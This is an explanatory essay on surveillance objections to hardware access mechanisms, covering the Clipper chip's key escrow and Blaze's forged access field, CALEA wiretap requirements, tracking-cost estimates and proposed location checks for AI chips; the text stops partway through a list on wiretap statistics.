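# Government surveillance concerns as an objection to access mechanisms in computing hardware

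## The surveillance objection and what it is weighed against

A hardware access mechanism is a feature, anchored in a device's chips or circuitry, that lets someone other than the user identify, locate or control the device or read its data. Governments have asked manufacturers for such features for more than thirty years. The Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993, would have let officials decrypt telephone calls. In 2026 Congress was considering location checks for the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Officials generally want these features for lawful access, meaning access under legal authority such as a warrant, a court order or a statute. One of the oldest objections from opponents is that the features expand the state's power to watch people, whatever purpose first justified them.

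Part of the dispute is over the word "backdoor". Engineers use it for a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections, often without the owner's knowledge. Critics also apply it to features that a government discloses and limits by law, a usage that supporters dislike. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said "We want to use the front door, with clarity and transparency". In *Keys under doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) treated this remark as the closest they could find to a statement of what officials required.

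### Content, identity, location and control

Encryption scrambles content, meaning what people say and store, so that only someone with the key can read it. Under key escrow, a third party keeps copies of the keys so that officials can obtain them later. Telephone networks have a lawful-intercept interface, which companies use to carry out wiretap orders.

A device can be identified by its serial number, which is enough for many purposes. Remote attestation is stronger because the chip uses a secret key inside it to prove its identity and the state of its software to a distant computer. Both methods let an observer link separate records to one device, and often to one owner, without revealing the contents of anyone's messages.

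Location verification means checking that a chip is in a permitted area. How much this reveals depends on the device the chip is in. Readings from a server show the address of a data centre, while a month of readings from a phone shows where its owner sleeps, worships and sees a doctor.

Control raises a different concern from surveillance, because it gives officials power without necessarily giving them knowledge. A kill switch, for example, lets someone other than the user disable a device remotely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a "region locking" feature that shuts a device down unless it can verify that it is close enough to an authorised server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips which enforce agreed rules by themselves would have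 less need to report anything to regulators. A feature can therefore severely limit the owner's independence while having a fairly mild effect on privacy, so the surveillance objection applies to it only in part.

### Why it matters that the mechanism is in hardware

Software can do most of this too, but users can't delete a circuit the way they can delete an app they distrust. Firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, is nearly as hard to replace when the chip accepts only code with the maker's cryptographic signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposals for regulating AI through its chips, notes that high-end processors such as Nvidia's H100 already have signed firmware in some form. Those protections were developed to keep intruders out. O'Gara and colleagues observe that much of the earlier work on chip security aimed to protect the user's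 privacy, whereas a mechanism for monitoring AI chips has to treat the user as a possible attacker. The mechanism is useful to a regulator because it resists the chip's owner, which is also why it alarms objectors.

A feature in silicon also ships to every buyer, including the great majority whom officials don't suspect of anything, and it stays for the life of the device. That life is short for AI chips, which O'Gara and colleagues assume last about three years. The feature is not completely fixed, because the maker can usually update the firmware after sale. An update can narrow what the mechanism does or expand it beyond what the device's owner agreed to.

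### Five claims inside one objection

People who raise the surveillance objection often treat several claims as one. The claims need different evidence, and some can be true of a mechanism when others are not.

1. *Built-in access makes surveillance cheaper, so there is more of it.* Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, a critique of software that would scan people's phones for illegal material, argue that democracies protect their citizens partly by making searches expensive. They give the average cost of a US wiretap in 2020 as $119,000. Testing the claim takes two numbers, the cost per target and the count of targets, before and after.

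2. *Its use spreads beyond the first purpose.* The usual name for this is function creep. Abelson and colleagues point to Green Dam, a program that China ordered onto all new PCs in 2009. Its promoters advertised it as a pornography filter, yet it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. That is a weaker example than it looks, because a feature present from the start is disguise and not drift. A proper test needs a first purpose that was genuine and a later use that the original rules did not cover.

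3. *Insiders or outsiders misuse it.* An employee may look up someone for private reasons, or a foreign intelligence service may break in. In their 2015 article Abelson and colleagues recall that Chinese agents hacked into Google and read its database of surveillance targets, presumably for counterintelligence.

4. *Secrecy defeats oversight.* Police cannot warn a suspect about a wiretap, so the person with the best reason to complain does not know there is anything to complain about. Scanning for illegal images adds a further difficulty, which the 2021 report brings out: no one may lawfully publish the list of forbidden images, so outsiders cannot check what else is on it. The thing to look for in each case is whether anyone outside the agency could count the uses and detect the improper ones, and how long that took.

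5. *Fear of it changes behaviour and trust.* People may say less, or foreign customers may buy elsewhere. This can happen even if the mechanism does nothing, provided enough people believe in it. It is also the hardest claim to measure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019), the work of a group of former officials, computer scientists and civil-rights advocates, records the worry that users would refuse security updates if they suspected police of using them. It also records the reply that nobody had yet produced evidence of it.

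### What it costs to follow a car

The first claim has the best numerical support. In *United States v. Jones*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2012, police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) calculates what it would have cost to get the same information by other means.

They start from an FBI agent's pay and benefits, about $130,962 a year for 2,600 working hours, or roughly $50 an hour. Running a car adds about $5 an hour, on the assumption that the suspect drives a quarter of the time at 35 miles per hour and that each mile costs 55.5 cents. To follow a car without the driver noticing, agents box it in with five cars:

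5 agents × $50 + 5 cars × $5 = $275 an hour

Twenty-eight days contain 672 hours, so the operation costs 672 × $275 = $184,800. With a GPS device, two agents spend an hour fitting it and an hour removing it, which makes four agent-hours, and the tracking service charges $40 for the month:

4 × $50 + $40 = $240, and $240 ÷ 672 hours ≈ $0.36 an hour

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
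|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covert | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location supplied by Sprint | $0.04 | $30 |

By these totals, the five cars cost 770 times as much as the GPS device. The estimates are rough because they leave out the price of equipment and the hours spent studying the results, and the phone figure is what the carrier Sprint charged police in 2009, not what the service cost to provide. Another assumption instead understates the gap, since the five-car team has one agent per car, while Bankston and Soltani put two in a car that follows alone. Two agents in every car would bring the hourly cost to $525.

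The bottom two rows of the table matter most for hardware mechanisms. Of the $240 for GPS tracking, $200 pays for agents to reach one particular car twice. Tracking a phone doesn't require that labour, because the suspect bought the tracking equipment and carries it. When a mechanism ships inside every device, the only expenses that grow with each new target are any that the law or the carrier imposes.

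Lower cost alone does not prove that officials watch more people, but the essay gives figures suggesting that they did. When the Court decided *Jones*, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Covertly tailing 3,000 people with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, and the Bureau employed 13,785 for all purposes, so most of that tracking could not have happened without the trackers. These figures do not show whether the tracking was bad, since a police force that follows more genuine suspects for less money is doing its job well. Bankston and Soltani accept this, but they object to large jumps in police power that arrive without new legal limits to match.

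The strength of the objection also depends on what the mechanisms are compared with. Five cars make a dramatic baseline, but officials now have many other means of surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues, who take the risk of government misuse seriously, mention facial recognition and internet censorship and call the additional effect of AI chip mechanisms "unclear". A chip that confirms a data centre's address adds little if the authorities already know it, but a mechanism that told them who was renting the machines inside would add a good deal if they did not know.

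### Abuse by the authorised, theft by everyone else

Public debate often merges the surveillance claim with a separate claim about security. The surveillance claim is that the party authorized to use the access will abuse it, while the security claim is that someone without authority will steal it. The two are independent, because perfect protection against theft would remove only the security concern, and a government that never broke or stretched its own rules would remove only the surveillance concern.

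*Keys under doormats* is the clearest statement of the security claim. The fifteen computer scientists who wrote it say they take "no issue" with lawful surveillance orders that respect human rights. They object that a store of keys able to open everything would attract every capable attacker. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but they add that this is impossible if police want quick access. The article also discusses which countries respect the law enough to be trusted with access, but its central argument would apply even if the police were completely scrupulous.

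Thieves and governments call for different remedies. Better cryptography, tamper-resistant casings and split keys protect against thieves, but they do little to stop a minister who holds a valid key from misusing it. The usual remedies for that are courts, public reporting and narrow statutes. German law addresses both threats. *Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg* (2025), a study of access to encrypted communications, describes the rules for tools that police install on a suspect's device. The rules constrain the police by allowing the tool to make only indispensable changes, which police must reverse where possible. They also guard against outsiders by requiring up-to-date protection against unauthorised use.

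Misuse by insiders can be hard to classify, because a police officer who looks up a neighbour without a valid reason is still using a valid login. For the surveillance objection, this counts as abuse by the authorised party, since the mechanism gave the officer the means and only the agency's own discipline could have prevented it.

### What supporters want the access for

Supporters of access mechanisms do not see themselves as asking for more power. In their view, the public agreed long ago that the state may search private papers with a judge's approval, and phone makers have since changed that arrangement by a product decision. The Carnegie Endowment group gave the example of a woman whom the FBI arrests on suspicion of running part of a global money-laundering scheme. Some of the evidence exists only on her phone, she refuses to give the password, and the phone will erase itself if agents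 try to guess it. A federal judge who has read the evidence is ready to sign a warrant, but the warrant would not get agents into the phone. David Cameron, as British prime minister, argued that the country should not permit a means of communication that officials could not read even with a warrant signed personally by the home secretary.

A theory that privacy scholars use gives this argument some support. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work Bankston and Soltani draw on, holds that courts adjust the Fourth Amendment to keep a rough balance between police and suspects, tightening the rules when technology helps the police and loosening them when it helps criminals. By this reasoning, cheap tracking justifies tighter rules, while encryption that police cannot get past even with a warrant would seem to justify looser ones.

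Opponents dispute how much access the police have lost. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible. That did not happen, and Abelson and colleagues judged in 2015 that police had far better surveillance capabilities than in the 1990s. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, rejected the Carnegie group's starting point, that the occasional phone police cannot open is the problem to solve. The group, which was split over whether the law should require access at all, complained that agencies had not kept proper counts of the encrypted devices they encountered and the cases these came from. However, neither side's figures resolve the case of the woman with the locked phone, because plentiful evidence in other cases does not help with hers.

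Export enforcement has a different gap to fill. Export controls are rules on which goods companies may sell to which countries and users, and in the US the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs those on AI chips. An official can check the paperwork at the moment of sale. After that, a buyer can resell the chips to a firm in a third country, which can send them on to a forbidden one, and the seller's records will still look correct. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that chips are diverted on a large scale. The Chip Security Act is meant to close this gap by requiring a "chip security mechanism". In the committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that term covers any technical or physical method of checking whether an exported chip has been diverted.

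Supporters make two further arguments that opponents tend to overlook. First, a government that cannot trace smuggled chips may cut off sales to every country they might have passed through, so a reliable check could give honest buyers more freedom. Second, the export rules exist partly to keep AI chips away from foreign governments that would use them for surveillance. On this view, a modest loss of privacy for data-centre owners protects people whom an authoritarian state would otherwise watch more closely.

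Access mechanisms in phones would also expose far more people than those in AI chips. Nearly every adult in a rich country has a phone, but few individuals could afford a high-end data-centre AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that such chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. However, a phone warrant concerns a particular suspect and requires a judge, while an export check applies to every covered chip before anyone suspects its owner of anything.

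### Reasonable, necessary, proportionate

American courts judge government surveillance under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Officials conduct a search if they trespass on someone's property to gather information, or if they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A search ordinarily requires a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause. In *United States v. Jones*, the majority relied on trespass, because police had attached a GPS tracker to a car. Five justices, in two separate opinions, thought that four weeks of tracking violated a reasonable expectation of privacy regardless of the trespass. The privacy test is the relevant one for built-in mechanisms, because officials can use a feature already inside a device without touching it.

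It is hard to know what people reasonably expect when few know how often police use a given technique. Bankston and Soltani propose using cost as a substitute. They would have courts treat the use of a new technique as a search if it is at least ten times cheaper than the one before it. A radio beeper costs well over a third as much as tailing someone with five cars, so the rule would not make its use a search. GPS tracking costs about a three-hundredth as much as the beeper, so its use would count as one. They admit that the figure of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Police could still use cheap tracking under the rule, but they would have to go to a judge first.

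Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a government may limit privacy only by law and only in ways that are both necessary and proportionate. A court first asks whether a less intrusive method would work as well, such as on-site inspections instead of a tracking feature to catch smuggled chips. It then asks whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. Even if a key in every phone were the only way to open a few hundred of them, a court could find that it intrudes too much on everyone else's privacy.

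Courts in the two traditions can also intervene at different stages. In the United States, a court applying the Fourth Amendment would ordinarily have little to rule on until an official used a phone's access feature to conduct a search. European judges can examine the mandate itself. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the 2006 Data Retention Directive, which had required telephone and internet companies to keep records of whom their customers contacted, when and from where, without needing to find that police had misused any of those records.

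## The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

The US government developed the Clipper chip in response to a telephone encryption device. In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, which plugged in between a phone's handset and its base and encrypted calls with a 56-bit key. It cost $1,295 and was aimed at business executives, according to Gizmodo Australia's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023). The device used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government itself had published, and police could not feasibly have listened in on the calls it encrypted. Blaze (2011), who worked in AT&T's research laboratory at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly designed a replacement that allowed wiretapping. Officials persuaded AT&T to adopt it, and AT&T recalled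 the DES models. In return, the government promised to buy the new devices. The FBI (1993) reported in February that AT&T would make 9,000 of them for official use, at a cost of about $9 million.

President Bill Clinton's administration announced the plan on 16 April 1993. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented it as a voluntary programme that would give Americans better encryption than most products then on sale, while preserving the ability of police to carry out lawful wiretaps. It said the chip gave police "no new authorities", which was legally correct, since they would need the same wiretap order as before. Whether the chip gave them more practical power depends on which phone one compares it with. A Clipper phone protected callers from everyone except the government, which was more protection than an ordinary phone of 1993 offered but less than the device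 AT&T had been about to sell.

Export law gave officials some leverage over manufacturers. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but the law classed encryption as a munition, and firms would never get a licence to export products the government could not break. Blaze calls this restriction the stick and Clipper, which firms would be able to export, the carrot.

### A call between two Clipper phones

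*Key Escrowing Today*, a September 1994 article by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, gave the fullest public description of the system. Both had a stake in it. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the classified design for the government, and Smid managed the escrow programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They described a call as follows.

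1. Each caller presses a button, and the two devices agree on an 80-bit session key, which serves for that call only. They do this by exchanging public values from which an eavesdropper cannot work out the key.
2. Each chip builds a 128-bit block, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contains a locked copy of the session key. It sends this block to the other chip.
3. The receiving chip checks the field and will not decrypt anything until it has a valid one.
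4. The chips encrypt the digitised speech with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept classified. Its 80-bit keys are 24 bits longer than those of DES, so an attacker trying every key would face 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many.

The access field has three parts:

| Part | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key | 80 bits | Lets police decrypt the call |
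| Serial number of the chip | 32 bits | Tells police which unit key to ask for |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the other chip detect tampering |

Two layers of encryption protect the copy of the session key. The inner layer uses the unit key, which is unique to each chip. The outer layer covers the whole field and uses the family key, which all the chips share. A receiving chip can therefore remove the outer layer and test the checksum, but it cannot read the sending chip's copy of the session key.

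### What police would have done with a court order

The government kept a means of rebuilding every unit key. When technicians programmed a chip, a computer generated two 80-bit components that produced the unit key when combined:

unit key = component 1 ⊕ component 2

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Someone with only one component learns nothing about the unit key, because all 2⁸⁰ possible keys remain equally likely. Each component went to a separate escrow agent. In February 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno named NIST and a division of the Treasury as the two agents (Department of Justice, *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements*, 1994).

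Police would begin by taking an ordinary wiretap order to the phone company. If the calls were encrypted, they fed them into a special PC, the Decrypt Processor, which held the family key. It removed the outer layer of the access field and displayed the chip's serial number. The police then sent both escrow agents a certification that gave the wiretap's legal authority and duration and the serial numbers of the chip and the Decrypt Processor. A government attorney had to confirm that the wiretap was lawful. Two officers from each agent carried the key components to the listening post on floppy disks and loaded them into the Decrypt Processor, which rebuilt the unit key, unlocked the session key and decrypted the call. It could also decrypt calls that police had recorded while they waited. When the order expired, police had to erase the key, and if the agents received no confirmation of this,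 they would alert the Justice Department.

This procedure would have kept wiretaps expensive. NIST expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. American courts authorised 1,154 wiretaps in 1994, so the running cost alone would have been almost $14,000 per wiretap, even if every target had owned a Clipper phone. But the officers with floppy disks were a stopgap. The final system would send the components electronically, and its designers wanted police to be listening within two hours of a valid request.

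Other limits depended on people following the rules, because the chip did not enforce them. A unit key never changed, so anyone who kept one could decrypt everything the device had ever sent or would send. An industry group pointed this out when the government invited comments, and said that technology could prevent it. NIST replied in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that the first chips had no such controls but that later ones might. Another commenter wanted police to be able to hear both sides of a conversation. NIST agreed and required both devices to use the same session key, since with separate keys police would have needed an order for each party or heard only half the call. The serial number was less protected than the speech, because reading it took only the family key, which the police machine held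 before the escrow agents had received any request. The cryptography therefore split control over the content of calls between two agencies, but only the rules on wiretapping and on the machine's use protected the identity of the devices.

No one can say how well these rules would have worked in practice, because by mid-1994 the escrow agents had not released any key components for a real investigation.

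### Blaze's forged access field

Matt Blaze found the best-known flaw in Clipper using a prototype card that the NSA had given him. The card encrypted e-mail and files on a computer, and its chip included Clipper's functions. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) investigated what stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a valid access field.

The obvious tricks failed. The card rejected a field with a single altered bit, and it rejected a field left over from an earlier session key. However, a receiving chip doesn't know the sender's serial number or unit key, so it has nothing to test except the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values. A random string of 128 bits therefore has one chance in 65,536 of passing, and the sender can test guesses on their own card before transmitting anything. Blaze measured 38 milliseconds per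 guess:

65,536 × 0.038 seconds = 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

With one card, a sender needs about 42 minutes on average to find a forged field that the receiving chip will accept, and has about a 63% chance of finding one within that time. With 60 cards working in parallel, the average falls to about 42 seconds. The conversation then proceeds normally, but police who open the field find random bits in place of the serial number and session key.

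A 42-minute delay is tolerable for an e-mail but impractical for a phone call. Denning and Smid added that AT&T's phone device gave users no way to test fields and timed out if it did not receive a valid one quickly. They expected production cards to count bad fields and lock up after too many. Blaze doubted that anyone could build such a counter reliably, since a vandal could disable a stranger's card by adding noise to the line. A longer checksum would have been a better fix. With 32 bits, the same search on one card would have taken about five years on average, but the 128-bit field had no room for the extra bits.

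Two people who both wanted to avoid the escrow didn't need to search for a valid access field, because the receiver's chip could generate one and feed it back to itself without the sender transmitting any. In 1995 the cryptographers Yair Frankel and Moti Yung published a way to bypass the escrow in real time by attaching one device's access field to messages from another.

Blaze's methods did not let outsiders listen to Clipper users, though later retellings often present his result as proof that the chip was insecure. Blaze wrote that none of the methods reveals the contents of encrypted traffic, and that in one sense they make users safer, because the access field is itself a point of attack. They harmed only the wiretapper, so the flaw weakened the case for Clipper without confirming the fear of surveillance. A criminal with some technical skill could escape the escrow, while law-abiding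 users who left the device alone remained subject to it. In its reply to Blaze, NIST (1994) maintained that the technology met its "basic design objective" and that no one had to use it.

### A secret cipher and government key-holders

The civil-liberties case against Clipper did not depend on any such flaw. One complaint was that the public could not inspect the design. NIST replied that the escrow required secrecy, because if the NSA published Skipjack, anyone could build devices that used the strong cipher and left out the access field. Instead, the government let five outside experts, including Denning, examine the classified material. They found no significant risk that Skipjack contained a trapdoor or that any known method could break it. The NSA published the cipher in 1998, after the scheme had collapsed, and outside cryptanalysts found no trapdoor either. Skipjack therefore probably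 never had one, but for five years the public had to rely on the small panel's assessment. The design might not have stayed secret much longer anyway. NIST reported an estimate that a specialised laboratory with $1 million to $4 million would need one to four years to extract it from a chip.

Critics also objected that both escrow agents belonged to the executive branch, as does the FBI. No judge or independent body held a component of the key. The agents did not weigh the merits of a wiretap, and the rules required them to release the key once they had a proper certification. Opponents had reason to want a stronger check, since the CIA had opened and photographed almost 250,000 letters inside the United States between 1953 and 1973.

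Supporters thought doing nothing was the greater danger. Bunker (1994), in *Is it 1984?*, reported that Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, worried that criminals were discovering digital tools that let them work without fear of prison. Denning (1994), in *Encryption and Law Enforcement*, acknowledged that encryption protects people from illegal access to their information, but stressed that it also obstructs lawful interception. In a joint article, Denning and Smid described court-approved wiretaps as essential against organised crime, terrorism and public corruption. The last example runs counter to the view of wiretaps as a tool of the powerful. A reading list from the time, *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, quotes a complaint by Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel, about the critics' "romantic high-tech anarchism".

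The administration argued that criminals would have reason to buy phones that the police could decrypt, because even terrorists have to call banks and suppliers, who would have Clipper phones. This argument was reasonable only if the chip became the norm.

The government's request for comments in 1993 drew replies from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all those from industry and individuals were hostile. NIST counted how many of them raised each concern:

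| Concern | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials had not announced the details of the escrow system | 19 | 213 |
| The cipher was secret | 15 | 193 |
| The system might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| US firms would be less competitive abroad | 8 | 28 |
| The standard might be a first step to banning other encryption | 5 | 200 |
| Criminals were unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 |

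The right-hand column mostly reflects a campaign by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals. More than 80% of the 298 repeated its points. The industry column is more informative, though it covers few comments. Companies complained most about what they had not been allowed to see, and slightly more of them raised individual rights than foreign competition. NIST held that the chip was consistent with privacy rights because decryption required legal authority. It also held that the choice of escrow agents was up to the Attorney General and had no bearing on a technical standard. NIST approved the standard in February 1994.

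### Would it stay voluntary?

Much of the surveillance objection depended on whether the government would one day require the chip, since a voluntary one could not threaten anyone who declined to buy it. At the launch the White House had avoided the question, saying that it was neither proposing to prohibit encryption outright nor declaring every American entitled to "an unbreakable commercial encryption product". In January 1994, in a letter organised by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR, 1994), more than three dozen cryptographers and privacy advocates told Clinton that few users believed the scheme would be truly voluntary. They argued that the government's influence as a customer could drive rival products out of the market without any ban. Officials became firmer in reply, and in May an assistant attorney general, Jo Ann Harris, told a Senate subcommittee that the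 administration had "absolutely no intention" of mandating a particular kind of cryptography for private use.

Documents that the FBI released under the Freedom of Information Act in 1995 showed that the critics' suspicions were well founded. In February 1993, two months before the launch, the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department sent the National Security Council a briefing, FBI's *Encryption* (1993), which stated that technical solutions "will only work if they are incorporated into all encryption products" and that this required legislation. An undated FBI report quoted by EPIC (1995), the privacy group that obtained the papers, called for a law prohibiting cryptography that did not meet the government's standard.

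These papers are good evidence about intentions, but they don't show that Harris lied, since a president may refuse what agencies recommend and the administration never made Clipper compulsory. They are relevant to function creep because they show that the agencies that wanted the mechanism believed, before anyone had bought one, that it could not work within the limits the public was about to hear.

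### Polls, petitions and sales

In a poll of 1,000 Americans that Time (1994) published in March, two-thirds thought it more important to protect the privacy of phone calls than to preserve police wiretaps, and 80% opposed the Clipper chip after the pollsters told them about it. The second figure depends heavily on how the pollsters described the chip. CPSR's *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (1994) reported that 80% of the public opposed the chip, without mentioning that respondents had first been told about it. It announced a petition that more than 47,000 people had signed over the internet. The signatories came from more than 1,300 companies, and nearly a thousand signed from government and military sites. That was a large number of signatures for 1994, but people who were online that year were not typical phone users.

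Sales were a more direct test, and no real public market developed. In February 1994, CPSR (1994) estimated that the government had ordered 10,000 chips and that buyers would take 70,000 that year. AT&T was the only company to make a full product around the chip. In a caption to the Flickr photographs *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, Blaze writes that the government became the device's only major customer and left most of its units unopened in storage for more than ten years.

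### The reports of 1996 and 1997

The administration was giving ground by July 1994, when Vice-President Al Gore wrote to Maria Cantwell, a member of Congress who wanted looser export rules. He said the government would consider escrow systems with unclassified ciphers and private key-holders for computer networks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported this in *White House retreats on Clipper* (McCandlish, 1994). The government continued to promote escrow, using export permission as the inducement in the successor schemes that EFF lists. By 1996 it would let firms export medium-strength encryption only if they introduced escrow within two years.

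Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study cryptography policy. Its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, recommended policies that encourage the widespread use of cryptography. The committee opposed any law against making, selling or using encryption within the United States, and wanted export controls relaxed in stages. It advised the government to try escrow on its own communications first, and thought it too early to press escrow on everyone else. Most of the committee's members held security clearances and had heard the classified arguments, yet they concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without knowing those arguments. The committee also complained that officials had never fully explained why they had rejected other options.

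In 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. By then officials were proposing systems far larger than Clipper, which would cover stored files and e-mail as well as calls and give police access at any hour, within about two hours and without the user's knowledge. They argued that such a system would create a path to people's data that those people could not control, and would gather keys in places that would attract thieves and corrupt employees. A well-designed phone could already destroy its session key after each call, leaving nothing for a later thief to steal, but an escrow system has to preserve a way to recover that key. Scale was another difficulty, since thousands of products and police agencies in many countries would have to work together without a serious mistake.

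The paper took no position on whether governments should have access. Most of its argument concerns theft and engineering failure rather than abuse by the state. Several of the same people made the same argument again eighteen years later in *Keys under doormats*.

### Why the scheme failed

Poor sales are the immediate explanation for Clipper's failure, but surveillance fears cannot fully explain the poor sales. A device that cost over $1,000 and worked only if the other person had one too would have struggled regardless of who held the keys. Blaze blames both the escrow and the price. AT&T withdrew the original version, which had no escrow, too quickly for a sales comparison to separate the two causes. Clipper also had to compete with programs such as PGP, which gave computer users strong encryption for free, while its own secret cipher confined it to tamper-resistant hardware.

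The worry that Clipper would hurt exports is hard to separate from the fear of surveillance. A foreign company that refused to buy a phone whose keys the US government held would have done so because it expected that government to listen to its calls.

Fear of surveillance probably mattered most in keeping the scheme voluntary. Two hundred individuals asked for guarantees that other encryption would not be banned, and NIST answered that the administration had announced it would not propose a ban. It is impossible to prove that public hostility produced that promise, but it is hard to see what else would have, since the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department had all advised the opposite. Without a mandate, Clipper had to compete with products that did not share their keys with the government, and the agencies had already predicted how that would turn out. Critics who now compare the tracking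 of AI chips with Clipper are comparing it with a scheme that buyers were free to refuse. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records that NIST formally withdrew the standard on 19 October 2015.

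## Wiretap interfaces built into telephone networks

In October 1994, eight months after NIST approved the Clipper standard, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police can tap them. The access point is in the switches, the computers that connect one caller to another, so customers cannot avoid it by buying a different phone. CALEA does not involve key escrow.

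Police had traditionally tapped a phone by attaching a wire to its line. Mobile phones, digital exchanges and services such as call forwarding made that harder, because a suspect's calls no longer had to pass along a single line. Supporters therefore described CALEA as a way to keep an existing police power effective, as they had described Clipper.

### Four duties, and an employee who starts the tap

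Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a carrier's equipment must be able to do four things once police have a court order or other lawful authorisation:

1. Isolate one subscriber's calls and messages and let the government intercept them as they happen, without picking up anyone else's.
2. Supply call-identifying information, such as the numbers dialled, if the carrier can reasonably get it.
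3. Deliver both in a form that the government can send to a place outside the carrier's premises.
4. Do this without disturbing the subscriber's service, while protecting other people's communications and the secrecy of the tap.

The third duty lets agents listen from their own offices. Manufacturers must also supply carriers with the necessary features at a reasonable charge, under the U.S. Code's *Notices of capacity requirements* and the sections that follow it. The Attorney General estimates how many taps agencies will need to run at once, and carriers must have the capacity for that many. A carrier that lacks the capacity still counts as compliant until the government agrees to pay for the upgrade.

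Congress also set limits. Police authorized only to record the numbers a phone dials cannot use CALEA to get the phone's location, beyond what can be determined from its number. No agency may dictate the design of a network or forbid a new service. Carriers need not decrypt what their customers have encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the key. This last exemption left the government without the access to encrypted calls that Clipper was meant to provide.

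Police cannot lawfully start a tap at a telephone exchange themselves; an employee of the carrier has to activate it. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates carriers, also requires them to supervise their staff and record every interception, authorised or not, as *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, explains. Someone outside the police therefore sees the order and can refuse a bad one. But this safeguard is a legal duty on the carrier, so it does not prevent someone who gains control of a switch's software from using it to copy calls.

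The 1994 Act exempted "information services", which people then took to include most of the internet. But Congress also let the FCC extend the law to any service that was a "replacement for a substantial portion" of local telephone service, if the public interest required it. In 2005, at the request of the FBI and other agencies, the FCC used this clause to cover broadband providers and internet-telephony services that connect to the ordinary phone network. Universities and other opponents sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the order two to one in 2006. Providers had until May 2007 to comply.

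This was a limited form of function creep. The purpose stayed the same and police still needed the same orders, but the mechanism spread to networks that many people had believed exempt, under a clause that had been in the Act from the start. This is a reason to read a new mandate's definitions as closely as its stated purpose.

### Counting the wiretaps

American courts were publishing wiretap counts long before CALEA passed in 1994, so the law offers an unusual chance to test whether built-in access leads to more surveillance. Judges authorised 1,154 wiretaps in 1994, a peak of 4,148 in 2015, and 1,735 in 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. The population grew by about 30% between 1994 and 2025, so the rate per head was only about one-sixth higher in 2025 than in 1994.

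Wiretap counts seem to follow drug enforcement more than technology. Narcotics was the most serious offence in 79% of the 2015 applications. In 2025 the Drug Enforcement Administration reported 416 wiretaps, down from 1,157 the year before, when it had been clearing a backlog. That fall of 741 was larger than the net national fall of about 550.

Wiretaps are still expensive under CALEA. The average one cost $92,963 in 2025, because officers have to monitor the calls and stop recording when the conversation is irrelevant. Unlike the phone tracking that Bankston and Soltani priced, a content wiretap still needs somebody to listen. This need probably limits the use of wiretaps more than the hardware does, but it may not for much longer if agencies can use software to listen instead.

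These figures are weak evidence in either direction, for several reasons.

- They count orders, and one order can capture a great deal. In 2025 a single murder investigation in California intercepted 298,626 messages in 90 days.
- Late returns change the totals. IVN, a news site, describes a year for which the courts first reported 1,891 orders and later 2,632. The 2025 count will probably rise too.
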